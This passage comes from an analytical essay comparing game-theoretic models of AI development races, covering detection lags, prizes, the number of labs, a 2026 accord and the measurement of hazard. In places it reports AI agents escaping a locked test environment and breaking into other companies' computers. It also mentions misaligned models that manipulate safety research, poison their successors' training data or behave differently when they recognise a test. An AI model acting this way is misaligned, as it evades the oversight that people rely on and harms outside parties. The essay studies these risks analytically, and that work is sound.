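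Evaluators could also make mistakes, and the grim trigger is a dangerous response to a false alarm. Suppose that in the running example an evaluator wrongly reports a breach once per unit of time on average, and that each firm then races forever. Pacing would be worth 0.392 instead of 0.400, so the firms would lose little. But a false report would eventually start a permanent race, which would be certain to end in catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh do not consider false reports, or whether a more forgiving response could deter secret racing.

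Companies have begun to give outsiders access to their internal systems. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. But finding vulnerabilities is a different task from measuring how fast a company's capability is growing. Charnock and colleagues also warn that the most capable models may be close to the maximum score on the benchmarks the paper recommends.

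### Danger before release

The assumption that a model is harmless until deployment is hard to defend. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a locked testing environment and broke into other companies' computers. Charnock and colleagues list other ways a misaligned internal model could cause harm, such as manipulating safety research or poisoning its successors' training data.

Changing this assumption reverses the effect of secrecy in the running example. Suppose that a model creates danger as soon as a firm builds it but earns nothing until release, and that pacing firms keep their internal models at the safety threshold. A firm that races in secret then faces the danger immediately but gets the extra profit later. At a hazard of 0.7, racing forever is worth 0.370 with no lag before release, 0.359 with a lag of 0.2 and 0.336 with a lag of 0.5, and it is never worth more than pacing.

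This is less reassuring if internal models are useful before release. Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used its Mythos Preview model, according to Charnock and colleagues. If internal models speed up research, a company that races in secret may increase its top speed as well as its lead. Fudenberg and Koh's game leaves out this effect because it fixes the top speed.

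### When firms can only stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm chooses only when to stop permanently. All of the danger is step hazard, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the final frontier lies between two limits in every equilibrium. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the starting point. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to advance no further. That expectation is optimistic because it ignores the profit the firm will lose to its rival's progress. If even a firm with that expectation wants to stop, either firm can end the race by stopping, since its rival will see this and stop too.

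With the profit function from the pacing game, the two limits are the same, but competition can push them apart. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm's profit is proportional to

e^(0.3A_i) × e^(A_i)/(e^(A_i) + e^(A_j)),

where the second factor is its share of a prize. The hazard is 0.2e^(0.4A), where A is the higher capability. When the firms are level, one more small advance raises profit at a rate of 0.8 per unit, partly by taking share from the rival. A firm far ahead gains at a rate of little more than 0.3, because it already has most of the prize.

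The lower limit is a capability of 1.9, with a 44 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. The upper limit is 3.5, with a 78 percent chance. In one equilibrium, both firms reach the upper limit, so competition can add up to 34 percentage points to the risk even when the firms observe each other perfectly.

### Waiting for the other firm to stop

In the second part of the paper, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay with a known average. During that delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the danger from its rival's progress.

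In the running example with a constant hazard of 2.5, stopping together immediately is worth 0.333 to each firm, and racing forever is worth 0.222. A firm that stops alone gets 0.154 if the other firm never responds. Both firms would prefer to stop together, but racing forever is an equilibrium if the average detection time is at least 0.25 (nine months on the three-year timescale). The general formula for this threshold is (λ − α + β)/(rα).

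With faster detection, the race eventually stops in every equilibrium, although each firm would rather stop second because the second to stop ends up with better technology and a weaker rival. Economists call this a war of attrition. It is short when detection is fast, because a shorter detection time reduces the advantage of stopping second but not the loss from continuing to race together.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the upper limit is at most roughly proportional to the average detection time. In this example, their general formula applies only if that average is below about 0.005, or five days on the three-year timescale. This is much shorter than the nine months needed to rule out endless racing.

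### When a rival may never stop

Firms may also doubt that their rival would respond at all. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm thinks its rival may be either rational or a "crazy" type that never stops. Trust is the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being rational. There are three possible results, and the percentages below apply to the example above with an average detection time of 0.2.

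- With trust below 78 percent, every equilibrium is an endless race and a catastrophe is certain.
- With trust between 78 and 88 percent, rational firms may either stop together immediately or race forever.
- With trust above 88 percent, there is a limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever, and it falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

Faster detection changes these boundaries in opposite directions. Suppose the firms are supposed to stop today and each is 75 percent sure that its rival is rational. A firm could wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If the rival is crazy, waiting leaves the firm 0.068 better off than stopping alone. If the rival has stopped, waiting leaves the firm 0.030 worse off at an average detection time of 0.5, but only 0.020 worse off at 0.2. Weighted by probability, the loss from waiting is 0.023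 with slow detection and 0.015 with faster detection, while the gain is 0.017 in both cases. The firm therefore prefers to stop when detection is slow and to wait when it is faster, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

Even faster detection solves the problem in another way, by letting a firm stop first without losing much. A rational rival will soon see that the firm has stopped and will stop too.

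| Average detection time | If one unit is 3 years | What rational firms do at 75 percent trust |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.26 | More than 9 months | Stop together or race forever |
| 0.15 to 0.26 | 5 to 9 months | Always race forever |
| 0.1 | 3.6 months | Race forever with a probability of at most 32 percent |
| 0.05 | 1.8 months | Race forever with a probability of at most 12 percent |

Cutting detection time from a year to seven months would therefore remove the only safe equilibrium, while cutting it to two months would make an endless race between rational firms unlikely. But no detection speed can stop a crazy rival. At 75 percent trust, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one of the two firms is crazy, in which case the race continues until there is a catastrophe.

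How much the harmful effect of faster detection matters depends on the parameter values. In this example it occurs at trust levels between about 65 and 80 percent, which seem plausible for competing companies. With the lower discount rate and other values in Fudenberg and Koh's own example, it occurs only between about 7 and 12 percent, when each firm is almost sure that its rival will never stop.

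### What depends on permanent stopping

In both papers, late detection weakens restraint because a firm's choice takes longer to influence its rival. Firms in the pacing game learn late that a rival has sped up, and a shorter lag never makes pacing harder to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin*, they instead learn late that a rival has stopped, and a shorter delay can do harm.

The harm depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. A firm that could restart would risk much less by stopping first, since it could rejoin the race if its rival failed to follow, so it would have less reason to wait for proof. This is a reasonable expectation, but Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting to future work and do not prove it. They justify permanent stopping by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure, which fits a company that closes a research programme better than one that agrees to develop more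 slowly.

The limits on the frontier also depend on the assumption that the danger ends when development stops. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the danger continue at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped. A firm then compares the profit from another advance only with the increase in future danger. If the hazard is constant, there is no increase, so even a firm whose rival has already stopped would continue forever. In the pacing game, existing systems also remain dangerous during a pause, but pausing can still be worthwhile because safety work eventually catches up.

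## More labs, a prize for the winner and one-time safety choices

In Fudenberg and Koh's gap game, two firms can change speed at any moment, and the race has no finish line. Most other models of AI races award a prize to the developer that finishes first, and many allow more than two developers. In the simplest, each developer chooses once how much safety to give up, and the danger is a single probability that the winning system causes a disaster. Their results differ on whether greater danger slows a race.

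### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A higher safety level slows the team down, so its performance is x − s. The team with the highest performance wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

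A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one has a lead of Δ. In equilibrium, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, or 1 if that is lower. If it chose a higher level, the other team could gain by reducing its own safety and overtaking it. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.25 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the teams are level, they cut safety to zero and disaster is certain.

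The table gives the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

Extra teams add danger because the best two are likely to be closer in capability, and because each team has to beat more rivals to win anything. They add the most danger when risk-taking matters more than skill. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, even two teams that knew nothing would accept a 50 percent risk at an enmity of 1, because cutting corners could make up for almost any difference in ability.

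*Racing to the precipice* finds, surprisingly, that information about where teams stand in the race also adds danger. Teams that learn they are level give up all of their safety to compete, while a team that doesn't know its position has less reason to expect that cutting safety slightly will win the race.

### When knowing more makes a race safer

This result depends on the assumption that even the slightest advantage guarantees a win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins and found that public information is then usually safer than private information.

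A 2022 draft of the same work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, multiplies a team's odds of winning by e^m for each unit of advantage in performance. The number m measures how decisive the race is, and Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which m is infinite. In one simulation, public information was more dangerous only when m was above about 6. At that value, a team with an advantage of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time, and a team with an advantage of 0.5 wins 95 percent.

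Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding. If capabilities are public, teams that are far apart can see that the race isn't close, and they become much more careful as luck matters more. Only teams that are nearly level still take large risks. If capabilities are private, no team can rule out a close race, so every team gives up some safety. It is still at least as safe for teams to know nobody's capabilities, including their own, but a company can hardly avoid knowing what its own models can do.

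Fudenberg and Koh recommend outside evaluators. In their game, seeing a rival's progress helps because a firm can respond to it, and the expected response deters cheating. In the one-time models, a team makes its only choice after learning its rival's capability, so it never gets to respond. The danger that Armstrong and colleagues found is therefore a stronger objection to revealing who is ahead just before a decisive deployment than to regular reports during a long race.

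The 2022 draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous. If the losers' systems count for half of overall safety and enmity is 0.9, teams that know nobody's capability cut their safety effort by 45 percent, unless it was already at its maximum. Caution slows only the team that takes it, but all teams share the benefit. Losers also tend to be less capable teams, which put less effort into safety. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the follower adds no danger, so their model leaves out both problems.

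### The laggard who cuts corners

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a tie is the most dangerous position. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a tie can be safer than a race with a clear leader, because the players in their model can wait and learn.

Two states build up knowledge about a technology, one level at a time and partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The chance of disaster depends on the gap between a state's knowledge and the capability it deploys. This resembles a safety gap, except that each state has its own gap and risks a disaster only when it deploys. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without danger.

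A laggard that waits may lose, but one that deploys at once has to use technology it barely understands. It deploys at once if enmity is high, so that it badly wants to avoid losing, and its weaker technology has a reasonable chance of success. In that case, catching up would lower the risk, because the laggard could deploy technology as powerful as the leader's with more knowledge. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is too weak, it prefers to wait. Catching up then raises the risk, because it brings a second state to the point of deploying.

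In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who had fallen behind made more unsafe moves, which fits the idea that laggards take risks out of desperation. But no player was ever so far behind that giving up was the best choice, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, the risk is often lowest when a laggard is that far behind.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety improvements can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard holds back. Above 20 percent, the leader does too, and the states deploy a weaker version if they draw level. Lowering the danger of an attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would reduce the overall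 chance again, since both states would already be deploying their most powerful versions.

These figures describe the safest equilibrium in each case. States that failed to coordinate on it could do worse.

### Racing at a loss

A firm may race even if it expects powerful AI to do it more harm than good. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and the AI it builds is more likely to cause a disaster.

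They also find that a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it had joined the race, so it "may as well participate and hope" to win.

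For example, suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner and a catastrophe costs everyone 30. If the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, the winner expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, which is −2. A firm that leaves AGI to a rival expects −9. Each firm would therefore prefer that nobody build AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the chance of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. In a market with few firms, more computing power can make AGI safer because firms spend part of it on safety. Limiting computing power could then increase the risk of disaster. Dziuda suggested combining fewer competitors with more support for each.

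Competition can speed up deployment, but Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that it may also lead firms to deploy too late, because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments. A race to the bottom becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, built a whole model around the temptation to race at a loss. In this model, which first appeared in December 2025, two developers decide when to deploy an AGI worth V. The chance that it is safe, π, grows with the time spent on safety research. Deployment costs the leader I. If the system is safe, the follower receives a share S of its value, and if it is unsafe, each developer loses D. The expected payoffs are:

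- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A developer prefers leading to following when V is above

V_P = I/((1 − 2S)π).

The damage D is missing from this preemption threshold because both developers suffer it equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only when the leader's payoff is positive, which requires V to be above the survival threshold,

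V_S = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In this range, a developer expects a loss from deploying but deploys anyway because it fears losing the race.

Using the numbers above, with a deployment cost of 1 and no prize for the follower, the preemption threshold is 1.4 and the survival threshold is 14.3. If AGI is worth 10, which is between the two, the leader's expected payoff is −3 and the follower's is −9. Doubling the damage from 30 to 60 raises the survival threshold to 27.1 but doesn't change the preemption threshold, so greater danger widens the suicide region between the thresholds.

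The condition Tan gives for this region to exist includes V, although neither threshold depends on it. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derived the correct one. For a follower's share below one half, the preemption threshold is lower than the survival threshold when

D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)).

If the winner takes everything, S is zero and any expected damage is enough. In the example, if the follower gets a quarter of the value, the damage must exceed 1.7. If the damage is 30, the region disappears only once the follower's share reaches 47 percent.

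Tan's conclusion that even an unlimited catastrophe would not deter a race is too strong, because the comparison between leading and following assumes that somebody will deploy now. If each developer in the example expected the other to wait, deploying would give it −3 instead of 0, so waiting would also be an equilibrium. The same shared catastrophe deters the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model because one firm's restraint can lead the other to hold back too.

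Tan nearly concedes this when he discusses monitoring. A leader that can verify that its rival cannot yet deploy can ignore the fear of losing and wait until deployment is worthwhile. But he expects monitoring to become destabilising near the end of the race, when a laggard sees that its rival is about to win and rushes out an unsafe system, much like the desperate laggard that Stafford and colleagues describe.

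Besides monitoring, Tan proposes guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize and requiring collateral, which a developer posts before deployment and loses if it deploys without a safety certificate. For developers to choose as a planner acting for both would, the collateral must equal twice the damage D, because the planner counts both developers' losses. That would be 60 in the example, where the system is worth 10. Tan admits that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, but smaller amounts would still raise the preemption threshold.

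Danger can speed up deployment if developers trust their own systems more than their rivals'. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 75 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. If an unsafe system would cause damage of 30, deploying first lowers the expected damage by 1.5. That exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so the developer would rather deploy a system with no commercial value than let its rival deploy first. This motive grows with the potential damage.

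### Three labs and a prize

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* combines a finish line with a hazard rate. Three labs develop AI through a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. It spends 5 percent on safety and uses the rest to serve customers.

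A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps some value and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving early makes a lab more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab with a one-year lead over two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

To see what a lab gains from delay, let v be the amount by which one more month's delay at every lab would lower the cumulative hazard. Each lab accounts for a third of the total, so a lab that delays alone lowers it by v/3. In return, it receives its profits a month later and has worse odds of winning. It therefore accepts the delay only if

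v/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)p/N,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds, and p is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Multiplying by N gives

v ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)p.

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and p = 0.5, the right-hand side is 8.3 percent a month. If a rule delays every lab equally, no lab's odds of winning change, and the industry counts the whole reduction in hazard. The industry therefore accepts another month's delay whenever v is at least 0.25 percent.

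| What the labs respond to | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize, and a third of the hazard they add | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize, and all of the hazard they add | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A third of the hazard, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
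| Common rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months it has grown about 2,900-fold. A research share of 0.06 percent is then still more computing power than a lab had in total at the start.

The common rule maximises only the labs' combined profits, and in the model the labs earn nothing before the takeoff ends. A lab that had to pay its bills from new products could hardly accept a 69-month takeoff. If the rule can delay the end by at most 12 months, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

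### How much of the risk comes from the prize?

Moving from racing to the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 69 percentage points. Removing only the prize for speed would lower it by 63 points, or 91 percent of that reduction. But if the labs first had to count all of the hazard they add, the chance would fall from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the prize would then lower it by another 27 points, or 39 percent of the full reduction.

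The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard will give up a private gain, including better odds of the prize, only for three times the reduction in hazard that a lab counting all of it would require. Either cause alone is too weak to sustain a fast race. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference.

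These shares also depend on how dangerous the takeoff is. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the prize accounts for 69 percent of the difference when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when he removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so the shared hazard accounts for more of the difference than the prize does.

Blaming the prize is somewhat circular. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research and then chooses κ to make that their best choice, so the prize has to account for whatever discounting and the shared hazard can't explain. Evidence about how much a month's lead is worth to an AI company would test this explanation, but the model doesn't provide any.

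### More labs, open publication and lone restraint

In Gan's race model, the takeoff lasts 28 months with two labs, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five labs, they spend everything except the 5 percent for safety on capability research, the takeoff shortens to under 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. Each additional lab gives the others one more rival to win the prize from, and each lab takes a smaller fraction of the hazard into account.

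These results assume that the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab instead adds its own full hazard, having more labs can lead each one to slow down. Overall risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because a catastrophe can start in more places. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms add risk, but their model divides a fixed stock of resources among the firms, while each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power.

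Complete openness would slow the race as much as the common rule does. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier. No lab could get ahead, so research would no longer improve anyone's odds of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also advance every lab's systems, so each lab would take into account the full hazard its research creates.

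Gan treats this as an ideal case. A lab that publishes late keeps a lead in the meantime, private research brings the contest back, and foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. He also assumes openness without explaining why labs would choose it. A lab that kept one valuable finding to itself would gain an advantage over all the others, so somebody would have to enforce publication. Publication helps because it gives rivals the findings themselves, whereas revealing only capabilities can make evenly matched teams more reckless in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

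Restraint by a single lab achieves much less. The next table compares one lab's restraint with a rule that holds all three labs to the same research share.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one lab restrained | Catastrophe, all labs restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In these cases, the rivals slow down a little. When one lab holds back, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe. But each further month's lead may improve their odds by more than before, which tempts them to speed up. With N labs, a small act of restraint makes rivals more cautious overall only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value of a company without the prize, which is 3 times with three labs and 8 times with four. Gan's main scenario has three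 labs and a prize worth exactly 3 times that value, so a small act of restraint has no effect on the rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic and expect competitors to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution.

### The White House Accord

The US president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, together with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia. Gan says each company promises four layers of protection: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention the speed of development.

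Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. It could reduce risk to a limited extent by making labs work harder on safety. If every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would spend the other 75 percent on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the labs also followed a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1 percent. Turning the accord's four layers into law would make them binding but would leave each lab free to choose its speed.

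This is a fair reading of the accord's text, but Gan's model leaves out one way audits might slow a race, because his labs choose a research share once and never react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, auditors who quickly revealed that a company had exceeded a safe pace could make it possible for companies to keep to that pace without any rule on speed. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so it doesn't secure this benefit either. Its signatories do promise to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could let them agree on more, although Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

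### Where the fit breaks down

If the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes racing labs choose to spend half of their computing power on capability research. The same total danger is then concentrated in a shorter time, so each month spent holding a dangerous system carries more risk. With a nine-month takeoff, a month's delay at a 50 percent research share adds 6.4 percent in exposure, compared with 2.6 percent in the 18-month scenario, while the benefit from safety research is about 11 percent in both. A lab whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better by slowing almost to a stop or by racing as fast as possible than by matching them.

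The fit also fails when more than about 79 percent of the hazard is state hazard, because slowing down then adds too much exposure. The labs still race in both cases. If Gan keeps κ at its original value and shortens the takeoff to nine months, the labs race at the maximum speed and the chance of catastrophe is 77 percent.

It fails for a different reason when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Discounting and the shared hazard would then push labs beyond a 50 percent research share even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't directly comparable because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff, but if the danger at full speed is that low, a contest for leadership isn't needed to explain why labs race.

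### What holds across the models

More competitors mean more risk in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and in every case Gan calculates. The models differ in their assumptions about resources and about where a disaster can start, which makes the shared result more convincing than any of the individual numbers. The main exception is Choi and colleagues' finding that firms may wait to learn from each other.

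Developers also tend to offset part of any safety gain by taking more risk, as in Gan's model. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a modest safety improvement can leave everyone in more danger. Fudenberg and Koh find the same effect when better safety work lowers the hazard just enough to make racing attractive.

The effect of danger changes direction from one model to another. A higher hazard favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's game, makes no difference to Tan's preemption threshold, and hastens deployment by a developer who thinks its rival is less careful. The results differ because danger deters a developer who can make catastrophe less likely by holding back, but not one who expects somebody else to cause it anyway.

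Stronger rivalry can also either make a race more dangerous or make pacing easier. More enmity or a larger prize makes the finish-line races more dangerous, because a developer can hope to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's game with a constant hazard, raising β, the harm that a rival's progress does, from 1 to 1.5 lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes possible from 0.5 to 0.25. Each firm sees the other's progress at once, so neither can gain a useful lead, and a higher β only makes a joint race less profitable for both.

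The models disagree most about information and close races. Public knowledge of capabilities is harmful if small advantages decide the winner and developers choose their level of safety only once, but helpful if luck matters or developers can respond to what they learn. Armstrong and colleagues find that a level race is the most dangerous kind, while Stafford and colleagues, whose players become more careful as they learn, find that it can be safer than an uneven one. Helping a trailing developer catch up could therefore prevent a reckless deployment or start a closer race, depending on how desperate and capable that developer already is.

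## Putting numbers on the hazard

Applying these models to real companies requires measuring at least five things: how capable the best systems are, the highest level of capability that current safety work can handle, how the hazard depends on the gap between the two, how fast safety work advances, and what a company earns by moving ahead. Researchers routinely measure capability, although they disagree about what the results mean. Modellers rely mainly on judgment for the other four.

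| Quantity | Nearest thing to a measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability frontier | The length of the tasks models can complete | Unreleased models, and a scale on which equal steps mean equal danger |
| Safety threshold | Tests of how well monitors catch misbehaving models | A unit shared with capability |
| Hazard curve | Forecasters' totals for a whole period | How the total divides between months and capability levels |
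| Speed of safety progress | A value inferred from those forecasts | Any observed fall in the hazard |
| Profit terms | Values the modellers choose | Data on how profits respond to a lead |

Some data supports a few of the inputs. Gan's six-month doubling time for computing power matches the growth since the early 2010s in the computing power used to train machine-learning models, though he applies it to all the computing power a lab owns. Companies could also disclose how much computing power they use for capability and safety research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that they do so regularly and that an independent auditor check the figures. The hypothetical company in their sample disclosure uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research and 4 percent for all other research.

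### Capability in hours of human work

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person with relevant expertise two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks and 66 new shorter ones.

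In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. One difficulty is that the test tasks become too easy for the models. METR (2026) had noted in February that human contractors finished most of the tasks used in the original time-horizon calculation in eight hours or less. If a model passes nearly all of those tasks, its time horizon could be ten hours or a hundred.

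Test tasks may also be easier for AI than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons doubled every four months, a 33-fold difference would equal about 20 months of progress, which is longer than the takeoff period in Gan's scenario.

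The choice of test affects the apparent speed of progress too. Epoch AI, a research group, found a recent acceleration on three metrics but not on a fourth. The three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to improve. The fourth had only about a year of earlier data, so any acceleration would be hard to detect.

Outsiders know even less about unreleased systems. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and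 that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

If safety work advanced at half the historical speed of capability, the gap would widen by 0.8 units a month at the low end of that range and 2.5 at the high end. Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that firms know this rate exactly.

### Units and the shape of the curve

Suppose, leaving safety work aside, that the hazard is 1 percent a month for each hour of a model's time horizon. Models with horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours then carry hazards of 1, 2, 4 and 8 percent a month. The hazard is a straight line when plotted against hours but an exponential curve when plotted against the number of doublings, because each doubling adds twice as much hazard as the one before. Hours and doublings are both reasonable units of capability, and the test results give no reason to prefer either.

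The choice of unit can even determine whether the gap has grown. Suppose the frontier moves from 8 to 32 hours while the safety threshold moves from 2 to 8 hours. The gap grows from 6 to 24 hours but stays at two doublings. A hazard that depends only on the gap would rise with the gap measured in hours and stay constant with it measured in doublings.

Fudenberg and Koh's model restricts this choice. A firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time, so the model measures capability by how long it takes to develop at full speed. If time horizons double at a steady rate when companies race, a unit of capability corresponds to a fixed number of doublings. The model requires a concave hazard, so each doubling must then add no more danger than the one before. A hazard of 1 percent per hour of time horizon would violate this. To check the assumption, someone would have to estimate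 the hazard itself at several levels of capability, which benchmark scores don't measure.

### Looking for a safety scale

Nobody has a measure of safety equivalent to the time horizon. The closest project is in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which set the goal of finding scaling laws for automated monitors, AI systems that watch other AI systems for dangerous behaviour. A scaling law would be a formula for how a monitor's effectiveness changes with, for example, the capability of the model it watches.

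Such a law could put safety and capability on the same scale. One could define the safety threshold as the time horizon of the strongest model whose dangerous actions a monitor catches 99 percent of the time. If the threshold were 4 hours and the frontier model's time horizon were 32 hours, the gap would be three doublings. If the threshold doubled every eight months and the frontier every four, safety would advance half as fast as capability, and g in Fudenberg and Koh's model would be 0.5.

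Monitoring tests could also help put numbers on Gan's model, in which safety knowledge scales down the hazard. A monitor that stopped nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise be catastrophic would cut the hazard to a tenth. This would add ln 10, or about 2.3, to the stock of safety knowledge, as much as 27 months of ordinary safety research adds in his scenario.

But tests use staged attempts, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Even a perfect test would measure only the proportion by which monitoring reduces the hazard. Estimating the hazard itself would also require knowing how often models attempt something catastrophic in real use.

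### Where the 75 percent comes from

Without measurements, Gan starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published it on August 5 in *How to pace the US frontier*, after spending "the better part of a week" on proposals for slowing AI development in the United States. Under one proposal, a safety-case regime, independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the risk it was about to create, and the government would cap that risk.

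Lifland and colleagues gave an example of how the government might choose the cap. In it, the assessors conclude that the takeoff period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, which the regime reduces to around 40 percent. They gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. They also noted that METR's existing risk report contains no quantitative risk estimates, which the regime would need.

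The example also includes a risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. A 40 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Spread over 18 months, that is 0.95 percent a month for each company. Spread over the 30 months that Gan's version of the regime lasts, it is only 0.57 percent. The example therefore fits a regime with little delay better than one with a year's delay, although "roughly 1 percent" could describe either rate.

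### From three judgments to 8.3 percent a month

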